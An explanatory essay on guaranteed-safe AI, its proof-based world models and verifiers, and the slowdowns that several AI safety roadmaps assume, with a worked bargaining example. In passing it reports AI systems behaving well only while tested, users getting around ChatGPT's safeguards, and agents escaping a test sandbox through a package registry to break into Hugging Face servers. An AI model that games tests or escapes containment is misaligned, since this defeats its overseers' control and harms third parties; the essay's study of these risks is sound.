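# Guaranteed-safe AI plans and the coordinated slowdown they require

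## What guaranteed-safe AI is, and why its plans need time

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which developers give an AI system a numerical guarantee about its effects on the world, and outsiders can check that guarantee themselves. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a May 2024 position paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues. Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, and Skalse worked at Oxford. The paper's seventeen authors also include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, the physicist Max Tegmark, and several specialists in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct.

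Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI want to quantify the risk of AI systems the way civil engineers quantify the risk of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade, and engineers can now state the risk that a particular bridge will fail under a particular load.

### A power-grid controller as an example

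Suppose a utility wants an AI system to run a regional power grid, deciding each hour which power stations run and how much current each line carries. The utility will switch it on only if the chance that it causes a blackout within a year is at most one in a million. Ben Goldhaber, one of the paper's authors, used much the same case and the same figure on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*

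The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the controller's actions affect its surroundings. It covers, for example, how power flows when a line trips, how often generators fail, and how demand follows the weather. It can leave out most of the world, but it has to include every effect of the controller that is relevant to blackouts. The model can assign probabilities to some uncertain events, such as generator failures, because utilities keep records of them. Nobody has a trustworthy probability for what a saboteur will try next, so for cases like this the model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the guarantee then has to hold for all of them.

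The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. Here it is an upper bound on a probability:

P(the controller causes a blackout within 8,760 hours) ≤ 1/1,000,000

Someone first has to define a blackout (how many customers, for how long) and what counts as causing one, using terms in the world model. Under the paper's definition of guaranteed-safe AI, the numerical limit on risk should ideally come from collective deliberation about what a society will accept.

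The *verifier* is a procedure that checks whether the controller meets the specification relative to the world model. In the most demanding version, it produces a *proof certificate*, which is evidence checkable by a small, trusted program. An untrusted AI system may need an enormous search to find the proof, but the authors estimate that checking it takes only a few hundred lines of human-written code. The controller can remain a neural network that no one understands, because trust in it rests on the certificate.

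This division of labour predates the current interest in AI. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997, an untrusted supplier delivers a proof along with a program, and the user checks the proof against their own safety policy. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) extends the scheme to AI agents, which would attach a certificate to some or all of the actions they propose. Similarly, a *gatekeeper* is a system that lets an agent act only within limits the agent has been shown to respect.

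If no proof is found, Dalrymple and colleagues allow weaker results, such as an estimate of the risk that grows more accurate with more computing power. However, they rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only levels 8 and above as strong. At level 8, the verifier can quantify how much it has left unchecked. From level 9, it gives a firm upper bound on the probability of failure.

### What a proof covers and a test does not

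A finite proof can cover infinitely many situations without checking them one at a time. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes the usual method, which relies on an invariant, a property that holds in every starting state, is preserved by every step, and rules out the accident. For the grid, the invariant might be "the network can lose any one line without overloading the others". If that holds tonight, and every move open to the controller preserves it under every disturbance in the model, by induction it holds in every later hour. With a probabilistic specification, the proof can instead bound the chance that each step breaks the property and add up those bounds over the year.

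Testing covers only a sample of the situations a system could face. An engineer would need about three million simulated years without a blackout to conclude from simulations alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the controller causes blackouts less than once in a million years. Even then, the conclusion holds only if the real years resemble the simulated ones. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely, after which human drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it.

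Testers of language models face the same difficulty because they can try only a finite set of prompts. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A capable system may also detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. If it is powerful enough to change the world, it will create conditions that no tester sampled.

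A proof has a different weakness in that it holds only relative to its world model. According to the paper, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller with a flawless proof over n steps will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and n is the 8,760 hours in a year, that minimum is about 99.1 per cent. The remaining 0.9 per cent is more than eight thousand times the one-in-a-million risk that the utility agreed to. To keep the model's errors within that limit, ε would have to be below roughly one in nine billion.

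An incident in July 2026 shows how such an error can arise. Agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped an isolated test environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but its tests treated the package registry only as a channel for fetching software. The agents could also make the registry send requests to other machines. Kang and Kim point out that a proof that the environment, as modelled, contained the agents would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

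They name three further risks that remain after a proof. The checking program may have bugs. In 2026, the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed four that AI systems had helped to find. The underlying mathematical theory may be inconsistent, which is unlikely but cannot be ruled out from within the theory. And the formal definition of harm may not match what people meant by it.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the doubt that anyone could model the world well enough. First, every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can dispute them. Second, monitors can watch for signs that the model has gone wrong and hand control to a simpler backup. Third, if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last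 argument is the weakest, because a model good enough for a machine to plan with may not be one that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that for human behaviour there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

### What the 2024 paper says about timing

The paper comes closest to a forecast when it discusses proofs. It describes a training loop in which one AI model translates informal mathematics into formal statements, a second tries to prove them, and both are trained on the successes. Because prototypes of several parts already existed, the paper concludes that "a full solution may be realizable in the coming years". It gives no comparable estimate for world models or specifications, and no date for the framework as a whole.

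They also do not ask other developers to wait. They recommend an "anytime" portfolio of research, ranging from cheap evaluations to full proofs, so that the best available protection is ready whenever dangerous systems arrive. Partial successes, such as provably secure software or remote off-switches, would be useful on their own. They also expect the cost of the approach to fall with use. Testers must repeat their evaluations for each new AI system, whereas developers can reuse a specification and a verification method for many systems, which weakens their incentive to skip the safety work.

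The paper's background section has one remark that bears on rivals: solving the technical problems is not enough "if the solutions are not globally implemented". The paper leaves that political problem mostly to other writers. Goldhaber went somewhat further on the podcast, saying that applying the framework at full scale would take mass coordination and a mass marshalling of resources. He agreed with critics that even one domain would be a massive effort, but he was optimistic because he guessed that public appetite for such efforts would grow as AI advances. He did not call for a halt, and placed the approach between building ever larger models unchecked and shutting development down entirely.

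### Why the work needs time

The forecast about proofs has held up well. In October 2026 OpenAI published about 720 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, many of them with proofs in Lean. Proofs about power grids differ from proofs in number theory, but the search for proofs is no longer the obvious bottleneck it was in 2024. The search is still hard to schedule because, as Kang and Kim note, it may fail for a particular safety proof, there is no rule for when to give up, and some safe systems have no safety proof in a given theory. They conclude that engineers should design a system containing an AI agent so that it has a safety proof before deployment, rather than build it first and prove it safe afterwards. A developer who follows that advice will start later than a rival who ignores it.

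World models look slower to develop. On the paper's 0-to-5 scale for them, level 3 already requires human domain experts to audit the whole model, and no automatic checker can do the last part of the audit, which is comparing the formal model with the real grid. Specifications need a body with the authority to decide, for example, that one blackout in a million years is acceptable but one in a thousand years is not. If several countries are to rely on the same guarantee, they need an institution they all trust to make such decisions.

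AI can shorten much of the work. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to draft world models, propose specifications and find cases where two candidate specifications differ. This complicates the case for waiting, because a slowdown that also froze those tools would delay the safety work.

Whether anyone else has to wait depends on what the guarantee is for. The utility's proof protects its customers from its own controller, and a rival laboratory's next release does not make that controller any less safe within its model. But if a plan aims to protect everyone from every dangerous AI system, a single developer who stays outside can defeat it. Such plans aim to end the *acute risk period*, the time during which someone could build an AI system that causes an irreversible catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. (The community wiki entry *Acute Risk Period* defines the term more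 broadly, so that it also covers nuclear war.) *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an earlier plan by Dalrymple (davidad), had this aim and relied on a coalition of decision-makers to carry it out. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has since changed course, grew out of it.

It is not clear that the period has begun. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Axios wrote that AI would first have to get much better at several things, including long-term planning, evading oversight and gaining access to real-world systems. The Hugging Face agents did gain such access, so AI may be close to being able to cause a loss of control.

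The time available for safety work depends partly on *takeoff speed*, the rate at which AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far surpassing them. If people do all the research, progress is limited by how many researchers there are and how fast they work. Once AI systems do a large share of it, each improvement can speed up the next. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* puts the wider transformation of society at decades or less. OpenAI, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, reports early signs that AI is accelerating its own development and expects this to increase competitive pressure among developers and nations. If, for example, the modelling and auditing need five years and dangerous systems arrive in two, the plan is three years short, and a fast takeoff leaves little time to catch up.

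One way to fill such a gap is a *coordinated slowdown*, an agreement among competing developers or states to limit AI development. They may still release new systems, but later or after longer checks. A slowdown is called a *pause* when some part of development stops. The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to "pause giant AI experiments", which would have left smaller ones free to continue. Brookings recounts the letter in *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*.

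A *compute cap* limits an input to training, usually the amount of computation a developer may use on one system. Inspectors can measure computation more easily than capability. But as algorithms improve, the same computation produces a stronger system, so a fixed cap slows progress without stopping it. Governments could use a cap for either policy, by setting it at the size of today's largest training runs to pause anything bigger or by raising it on a schedule. Dalrymple and colleagues mention caps only in passing, as one of the legal limits that a verified manager of a data centre might have to obey.

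Anyone judging a guaranteed-safe plan therefore has to ask whether it needs others to wait, for how long, and what happens if they do not.

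## How to find the slowdown a roadmap assumes

AI safety plans seldom have a separate section on the slowdown they assume. Some include it in a licensing rule or a hardware standard, and others give a number of years without making clear who would have to slow down. A reader can work out the terms of the slowdown by asking six questions about the plan.

1. Who must hold back? It may be a single company, every company in one country, or all the states that can make advanced chips.
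2. From what? Training a system, running it and selling it are separate acts, and a rule against one may leave the others free.
3. For how long? If there is a number of years, check what it measures. It may be the length of a ban, a guess at how long the research will take, or a forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive.
4. Starting when? Some restraints begin at once, others only after a treaty or a new kind of chip exists.
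5. What ends the restraint? Look for one answer in case the safety work succeeds and another in case rivals refuse to join.
6. Is the slowdown a stated condition of the plan, a result the authors hope for, or something they leave unsaid?

A reader can check whether the plan answers the first five questions, but the sixth takes judgement. It helps to imagine the plan without the restraint and see which of the promised benefits remain, as all of them do for the power-grid controller.

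Four plans show how far the answers can differ. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful computers should run only code that carries a proof of its own safety. Tegmark and Omohundro want this in place for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the nonprofit ControlAI, is a plan to stop anyone, for 20 years, from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more powerful than people. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for hard limits on the computation that goes into AI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) proposes a network of nonprofit laboratories that would build AI to defend humanity against "rogue" AI systems.

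### Who holds back, and from what

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that governments require companies that make powerful hardware to build chips that run code only if it comes with a proof that it meets agreed safety standards. They compare this to drug regulation, except that the hardware would enforce the rule. The plan would first lock down nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then the chips that run AI, the factories that make those chips, and their supply chains. The rule would also cover training, since developers train systems by running code on the same chips.

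ControlAI's ban on superintelligence applies to everyone. Because nobody can yet measure how close a system is to superintelligence, the plan also bans several things that could lead to it. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, described these bans in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Developers may not build AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can break out of their computing environment, or systems whose abilities the developer cannot bound before deployment. Developers also need licences, which depend partly on how much computation they use. If an AI system outperforms human remote workers on the same tasks, regulators should treat it as having crossed a computation threshold, even if a more efficient algorithm let it reach that level with less computation.

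The ban on AI improving AI is broader than Miotti suggested when he stressed that other AI development would continue during the 20 years. He said the rule should prevent, for example, GPT-4 from considerably helping to develop GPT-5. It would allow AI transcripts of development meetings and AI-assisted chip design. He acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models to speed up their engineers' work. If governments enforced the rule, the leading laboratories would have to change their current practices years before any of them had a superintelligence.

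Not everyone would hold back equally, either. ControlAI wants a joint international laboratory, GUARD, to do more advanced research than private companies would be allowed to do, and to share the results with member countries once the results have been proven safe.

Aguirre's main limits would bar developers from putting more than 10²⁷ FLOP into an AI system or running one at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. By Aguirre's rough conversion, about a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips supply 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so the speed limit corresponds to about 100,000 chips. At that speed, they would reach the 10²⁷ limit in just under four months. That limit was higher than the total for any training run known when Aguirre wrote, so it would have banned no existing system.

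The essay also gives a lower pair of thresholds, 10²⁵ FLOP and 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which are easy to mistake for the cap. A developer above these thresholds has to report its computation to a regulator but may continue.

A second restraint applies to systems below the compute cap. Aguirre defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and considers that combination the most dangerous. Under the tiers in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, the developer of such a system would need a national authority to approve its safety plan before training. Before deployment, the developer would need a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is safe, which guarantees that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. The plan relies on guaranteed-safe AI mainly through these requirements, which a reader who looks only at the compute caps will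 miss.

Bengio's network places limits on its own members but makes no demands on rival developers. Members would keep confidential their defensive methods and any advances in AI capability they made along the way, and their rules would forbid them from using AI to seek military or economic dominance.

### For how long, and starting when

Only ControlAI gives a length for the slowdown. It says countries should introduce its measures immediately and that the measures should hold for at least 20 years. On the podcast, Miotti called the number a "forcing function" because planners have to ask whether each measure would really hold for that long, not just whether it would help a little. He also wanted to allow for how slowly governments build institutions. He estimated that superintelligence could arrive in three to 15 years, so the ban would still have five years left even at the end of that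 range.

Aguirre doesn't say how long the slowdown should last. In the body of the essay, the United States and China each decide for their own reasons not to build superintelligence, then make an agreement that others join. The example in the appendixes starts sooner and with one country, when the US government asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the cap. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there, or use chips made there. Registration of large training runs and new rules for chip makers follow within about a year, and an international agency comes later.

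To show how fast better algorithms could weaken a fixed cap, Aguirre also cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If the same held for the most capable AI systems, after five years a developer could do with 10²⁷ FLOP what had once taken almost a hundred times as much. To hold capability steady, the regulator would by then have to lower the cap to about 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which reporting begins today. Aguirre accepts that the cap may have to come down and that limiting computation could eventually stop being useful.

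Tegmark and Omohundro don't say how long the slowdown would last or give a date for its start. It would begin whenever a global standard for proof-checking hardware came into force. They cite median estimates from the forecasting site Metaculus, which in September 2023 put AGI in 2027 or 2032, depending on the definition, and superintelligence a few years later. A reader can use those dates to estimate how soon the hardware would have to be ready, but not how long anyone would have to wait for it.

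### What ends the restraint

Superintelligence would not automatically become permissible when ControlAI's 20 years end. Miotti said that humanity cannot afford to develop it "until we know how to control it", but ControlAI's summary gives no test for that. ControlAI hopes instead to build "transformative AI", powerful tools whose abilities and failures engineers can predict before they build them. To do that, it wants a science of intelligence with proper units of measurement. Miotti expects even controllable tools to need guarding, since a stronger system similar to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, could help someone design a pathogen. By June 2026 he was arguing for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

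The restraint in Aguirre's plan could end in two ways. First, the international agency could raise the cap if it judged that to be safe, and the appendixes suggest "provable safety guarantees" as the standard. Systems above the cap remain prohibited until there is an international agreement to allow them. Second, the US government would tell other countries from the outset that it might lift its own pause if they did not take similar steps. The pause would then end because diplomacy had failed, not because safety had been proved, and no one would be safer as a result.

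If a slowdown is meant to end with a proof, the reader should ask how strong that proof has to be. A revised version of *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's 2024 programme thesis, broadened one research area beyond firm bounds on risk. It also admitted estimates that become correct only in the limit, provided that the method included adversarial training, in which the system learns from deliberately difficult cases. ARIA put the resulting range at levels 7 to 9 on the scale for verifiers, on which Dalrymple and colleagues count only levels 8 and above as strong. A plan could promise "verified" AI at any of these levels, but a slowdown that ended at level 7 could be years shorter than one that ended at level 9.

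Tegmark and Omohundro would lift the restraint one program at a time, not on a single day. Each program must carry a proof to be released, and the requirement stays in force for later programs. People could still change the rules through formal procedures, such as a vote that the hardware checks.

| Plan | Who holds back, and from what | How long, and from when | What ends it | Status of the slowdown |
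|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023 | Makers and users of powerful chips, from running code without a safety proof | No length given; from the adoption of a global hardware standard | A proof, for each program separately | A possible result of the plan |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Everyone, from superintelligence and several routes to it | At least 20 years; immediately | Knowing how to control it, with no fixed test | A stated condition |
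| Aguirre, 2025 | Companies within US reach, then other countries, from exceeding 10²⁷ FLOP in total or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | No length given; from a US government request | An international decision to raise the cap, or other countries' refusal to comply | A stated condition |
| Bengio, 2023 | No rival developer | None | Does not apply | Unsaid, and not required of rivals |
| davidad's Open Agency Architecture, 2022 | Developers outside a governing coalition | Depends on the plan's stages | The end of the acute risk period | Implied by the coalition |
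| ARIA's thesis, 2024 | Competing developers | 15 years, as part of a condition | Safeguards that are ready to use | A condition |

The last two rows are historical. In March 2024 davidad added a note to the Open Agency Architecture saying that the ARIA thesis had made it largely outdated. ARIA has since replaced that thesis too. The newer document starts from the fact that AI agents can write software far faster than anyone can verify it, and aims to close that gap through mathematical modelling and formal verification. The 15 years can be attributed to the current programme only if its current text also gives that figure.

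### Cases where the reading is disputed

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan may not leave rivals free to carry on. Their one direct remark on pace is that control of the chip sector could be used to "limit the rate of advancement of frontier AGI", so the table records a slowdown as something the plan would allow. But they also expect that powerful proof-carrying programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. If the hardware rule took effect before anyone could turn them into verifiable code, the chips would not run them, and frontier AI would stop until the conversion worked.

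One reply is that the paper calls for specifications that match the risk, so developers might have to prove very little about an ordinary chatbot. Another is that, according to the paper, a system nobody understands could be made to supply a proof for each action it recommends, which would let the network itself keep running. Both make a halt less likely, but how much less depends on specifications that no one has written.

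One way to find the slowdown a roadmap assumes is to remove any limits on rivals and see which of its promises still hold. Provably secure servers and DNA synthesis machines would still be worth having, and the paper says so about cybersecurity. But its larger promise, a world where the only AGI anyone ever deploys consists of proof-carrying code, would fail because, as the paper points out, people with bad intentions can run open models on whatever hardware they can get. Either the new hardware has to be nearly everywhere before AGI arrives, or AGI has to arrive later. The paper doesn't choose between these or state that the promise depends on a slowdown.

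In *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI sets out three phases: first safety, then a stable international system, then the science for safe transformative AI. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti included the scientific work in the 20 years, along with the new institutions and global coordination, so the research would not have to wait two decades to start. He thought that with great haste it could all take less time. The 20 years are therefore better read as a deadline with a margin for delay. They are weak evidence about how long verification research takes, because Miotti based the figure mainly on the pace of governments.

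In Aguirre's essay, the cap on computation and the technical safety work support each other. Aguirre wants time for proofs, and his Keep the Future Human website says that systems combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure". In the essay, he also wants proofs to reinforce the limits, and compares them to strong materials for gates that will come under growing pressure. The cap also favors designs made of separate parts that people can understand, including davidad's Open Agency Architecture. These may take more engineering effort than one enormous network, but limiting computation makes the enormous network less attractive.

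Only the backstop against superintelligence in Aguirre's plan depends on the slowdown. Without the cap, he would lose that backstop, but his case for verified tools would remain, as would the liability rules that reward developers for building them.

Bengio's network has a different timing problem. Its defensive AI has to be more intelligent than the rogue AI it faces, and Bengio concedes that nobody yet knows how to build AI systems that are guaranteed to be safe. He expected superhuman AI within a few years to a couple of decades, and if it came early, the laboratories might not be ready. A slowdown would help them, but Bengio instead asks for public money, cooperation among democracies, and secrecy, so that attackers cannot learn from the defenders' work. These measures are meant to get the laboratories ahead of rivals who continue developing AI.

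### Reading a research timetable as if rivals stood still

Suppose a team estimates that it can turn a leading neural network into verified code in two years, while its competitors release a stronger network every six months. If the estimate is right, the team will finish with a verified version of a system that is four generations old. That version could be excellent for a hospital or a power grid, but it would do nothing about the newest system, which a plan to end the acute risk period has to address.

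Tegmark and Omohundro's answer to a question about timing makes this mistake easy. They ask whether full automation of program synthesis and verification will take decades, and reply that most AI researchers had recently expected GPT-4's abilities to take decades too. This is a good reason not to dismiss fast progress in verification, and what AI systems have since proved in mathematics supports it. But it is only weak evidence that verification will be ready in time, because the progress that speeds up the proofs also speeds up the systems that need to be proved safe. The order in which they arrive is what matters, and a breakthrough that brought both forward by ten years would not change it.

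The paper comes close to saying so. It describes two ways of getting verifiable code out of AI. In the first, an AI system writes down in code what it has learned. The paper cautions that this may take a system already at the level of AGI, by which time, according to some researchers, it will be too late. In the second, another AI system examines the trained network from outside and extracts its algorithms, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. This might work earlier, but the paper gives no date. A reader who wants to turn the paper into a schedule therefore has to estimate both how long the research will take and how fast the competition will move.

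A timetable can also depend on rivals continuing to develop AI. A team that plans to use next year's AI to find its proofs may be counting on a competitor to build it. If a pause stopped that work, the team's estimate would no longer hold. It helps to check which AI systems each research estimate depends on and whether the proposed slowdown would allow them.

### Reading a call for a pause as a need for one

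Bengio's article proposing the network presents the laboratories as a "Plan B" in case regulation fails, not as something to build during a pause, although he signed the March 2023 pause letter and mentions it in the opening paragraph. He warns that some countries may have weak rules, companies and armies may cut corners, criminals may ignore the law, and regulation may come too late. His blog post, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, starts from the same worry that AI will keep advancing and regulation will not be foolproof. In comments to a US government advisory committee, he also treats an international treaty and the laboratories as separate recommendations.

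He would presumably prefer both. But the network is meant for a world where restraint has partly failed, so objections to the letter, such as that China would never have complied, don't apply to the laboratories. A critic would do better to ask whether nonprofit laboratories could keep up with the richest companies in the world.

The same caution applies to Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others. His paper with Omohundro appeared six months after the institute's letter and does not ask for a pause. The argument that the paper needs a slowdown must rest on its hardware rule and its promise about AGI, both described above, and not on Tegmark's connection with the letter.

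Endorsements can mislead in a similar way. In a footnote, Aguirre says he would also support *A Narrow Path*, but notes that it would take even more political will and coordination than his own proposal. He does not adopt its 20-year figure, so if a summary of *Keep the Future Human* gives its slowdown as two decades, the number comes from *A Narrow Path*.

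## The international coalition in the Open Agency Architecture

The slowdown in the Open Agency Architecture comes from a coalition rather than a ban. In December 2022, davidad (David Dalrymple) proposed that a group of decision-makers build and jointly control one AI system powerful enough to end the acute risk period. The proposal contains no compute cap or list of forbidden systems. But the members would need years to build their system, and the plan fails if someone builds a dangerous one first.

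Dalrymple meant the system as a stopgap. He would have preferred AI that people could trust as a virtuous moral agent, and he expected humanity to need something like that in the long run. He feared that someone would build AGI before researchers learned how to make it trustworthy in this way, so he wanted a defensive system that required less insight into ethics.

In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation that Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie attribute the architecture's name and many of its high-level ideas to Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford. Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, objected to picturing advanced AI as a single agent that plans in private and then acts. He described an "open agency" in which some AI models propose plans, others help people compare them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan within a budget and a schedule. Any of these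 models may be highly capable, because the protection comes from separating the roles, so that the model proposing a plan does not also approve and execute it. Drexler thought such systems could, without one AI dominating the world, make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve, though this might take a level of human coordination that is hard to reach.

### From a world model to a deployed policy

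Dalrymple's system divides the work similarly. One part learns how the world works and what people want, another makes plans, and a third acts. In more detail, the work would go through eight steps.

1. Representatives of the members settle what is open to negotiation. An agenda-setting system helps them find principles and outcomes that they could trade off against each other.
2. AI modellers draft the world model from scientific data, and people review it in pieces, much as programmers review code. A version-control system records who has approved each piece, where members defer to one another and where they agree to disagree. Some modellers hunt for errors by looking for events that the model allows but that would astonish a scientist.
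3. AI "elicitors" help the members state what they want in the formal language of the world model. Some of them search for outcomes that satisfy every stated wish and that people would still hate.
4. A planner trains *policies*, rules that pick an action in each situation, by trial and error inside the model. It produces many of them, giving different weights to the members' wishes, while a simulator confronts each policy with ways it could go wrong.
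5. A model checker proves limits on how badly each policy could perform, relative to the world model. AI systems may guide the search for a proof, but they affect only how long the checker takes, not whether its answer is correct.
6. A bargaining solver works out what each policy is worth to each member and picks one, using a lottery where that gives a better deal.
7. The members read reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it. They then decide, for example by weighted majority vote, whether to deploy it.
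8. The deployed policy makes high-level decisions and hands out tasks to narrower AI agents, each with a deadline. An agent that does not shut down in time starts to lose reward. If the policy malfunctions, the members can delete it and go back to the earlier steps.

Building the world model would be the largest part of the work. Kolly and Segerie compare the model to a combination of Google Earth and two video games, with scientific laws at every scale from quantum chemistry upwards. It could include competing scientific theories without giving each a probability. The mathematics for this, *infra-Bayesianism*, combines ordinary probability with worst-case reasoning.

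The difficulty of that mathematics is a problem for a plan based on shared control. Kolly and Segerie report that Vanessa Kosoy, one of its inventors, believed only three people fully understood the articles on it. If members have to trust a model they can't read, the people who can read it have more control than the voting rules give them. Kolly and Segerie thought software that hides the harder mathematics from its users might help.

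### The four hypotheses

Dalrymple thought that the plan would work if four hypotheses were true.

The *Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis* is that people can train a world model accurate enough to end the acute risk period, and that a group of humans can understand all of it as well as they understand existing science. Dalrymple agreed with Kolly and Segerie that this would be one of humanity's most significant scientific projects, but he believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. One commenter on their article found that very implausible and doubted that anyone could use the method to build and run even a provably safe robot factory.

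The *Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis* is that there is a set of conditions that people can understand, that an AI system can feasibly meet, and that would make humanity's survival very likely. Dalrymple compared this to protecting someone's hearing, which you can do by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without knowing anything about music. He hoped to define many harms as violations of a boundary, such as the one between a body and its surroundings. The system could then prevent deaths from violence or pandemics, but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. This narrow scope should help a coalition, since governments that disagree about the good life can still agree on preventing pandemics.

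The technical half of the *Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis* is that developers will be able to train policies whose performance a formally verified checker can bound with high confidence. Kolly and Segerie noted that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022, although checkers for agents trained by trial and error still worked only in simple environments. The political half is that training such policies will become possible soon enough for switching to the method to be a strong Pareto improvement for an "implementation-adequate coalition". A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off.

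The *Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis* is that developers can time-limit AI agents so that even very capable ones do not entrench themselves past the limit. Dalrymple was "pretty confident" of this one. He also expected a failure of any of the four to show up before deployment, which would make the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

The phrase about the coalition comes from a standard for AI strategies that Dalrymple called neorealist. A strategy meets it if roughly a majority of the people who actually decide what happens in AI, weighted by their influence, would be better off by their own preferences than they would be on the current course. The standard does not require anyone to become less selfish, or the strategy to be as cheap or as fast as its competitors. But it does assume that the decision-makers are as well informed as is feasible. A real president or chief executive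 may not be, so a plan could meet the standard even if no one is willing to adopt it.

### What the members supply and what they give up

Coalition members supply the specifications. Each can state its own goals and keep its own version of the world model where the science is disputed. They also share control, because no policy goes into use until the collective review approves it.

The founding members would decide how long the top-level policy may run. davidad suggested they might choose "some number of decades", weighing the harm of locking in some decisions for that long against the time needed to solve a more ambitious form of alignment. Kolly and Segerie describe much shorter terms, such as a week for the top-level policy and a minute for a narrow agent. They report that davidad was optimistic about finding conditions that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone found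 a better solution. They warn that relying on such partial conditions for decades could be risky.

The length of the term matters to anyone who reads the plan as a slowdown. If the term were a week, the members could reconsider often, and the protection would lapse if they failed to agree on a renewal. With a term of decades, the system might hold off dangerous AI for as long as the 20-year ban in *A Narrow Path*, and outsiders would have no say in when it ended.

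The members also have to stop racing each other. The 2022 proposal does not say this, but Turan, Collins and colleagues, including Dalrymple, address it more directly in their May 2023 roadmap for a prototype. They accept that formal modelling and verification might slow AI development. They think the slowdown would probably be good if all the major laboratories committed to the method, because it would leave more time for safety. Without such commitments, some laboratories may find the method too burdensome and take a riskier path. In a July 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple described a similar premise for all his work from 2022 until 2025, that international coordination would make sure everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous followed his method or an equivalent one.

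That premise requires more than the neorealist standard does. A weighted majority might be enough to start the project, but to protect everyone it would also need a way to hold the others back or a lead long enough to finish first, and the 2022 proposal provides neither.

### A bargain between two countries

Suppose countries A and B have to choose one of three policies for how the system will police large data centres. Each country scores the policies from 0 (least favourite) to 100 (favourite). The scores are invented.

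| Policy | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring only | 100 | 0 |
| Remote monitoring, with inspectors if something looks wrong | 80 | 60 |
| Inspectors living at every site | 0 | 100 |

Turan and colleagues favoured *Nash bargaining*. The solver looks for the deal that maximises the product of the sides' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if there is no deal. Because the solver multiplies the gains rather than adding them, nobody has to decide whether a point for A is worth as much as a point for B.

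For the two-player case, Dalrymple had already written code that used "Random Dictator" as the disagreement point. Under this rule, a coin toss in this example decides which country gets its favourite policy, so each has an expected value of 50. The compromise in the middle row gives A a gain of 30 and B a gain of 10, for a product of 300. Either of the other policies would leave one country worse off than the coin toss.

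The solver can do slightly better with a lottery. If it chooses resident inspectors with probability p and the compromise otherwise, the product of the gains is

(30 − 80p) × (10 + 40p)

The product is largest when p is 1/16. A can then expect 75 and B 62.5, and the product rises to 312.5. davidad suggested taking the random numbers from a public source that anyone can verify, so that no member could rig the draw.

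Now suppose A is the larger country and insists on winning the coin toss three times out of four. The disagreement point moves to 75 for A and 25 for B. The best lottery becomes the compromise with probability 5/6 and remote monitoring alone with probability 1/6, which is worth about 83 to A and 50 to B. B's value has fallen by a fifth because somebody chose different weights before the solver ran, even though the policies and the countries' preferences are the same.

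B could also lie. If the fallback is a fair coin toss and B claims that the compromise is worth only 40 to it, the solver raises the chance of resident inspectors from about 6 per cent to 27 per cent. B's true score then rises from 62.5 to about 71, while A's falls from 75 to about 58. A proof that the chosen policy meets its specification would not reveal the lie, because the lie is about what B wants.

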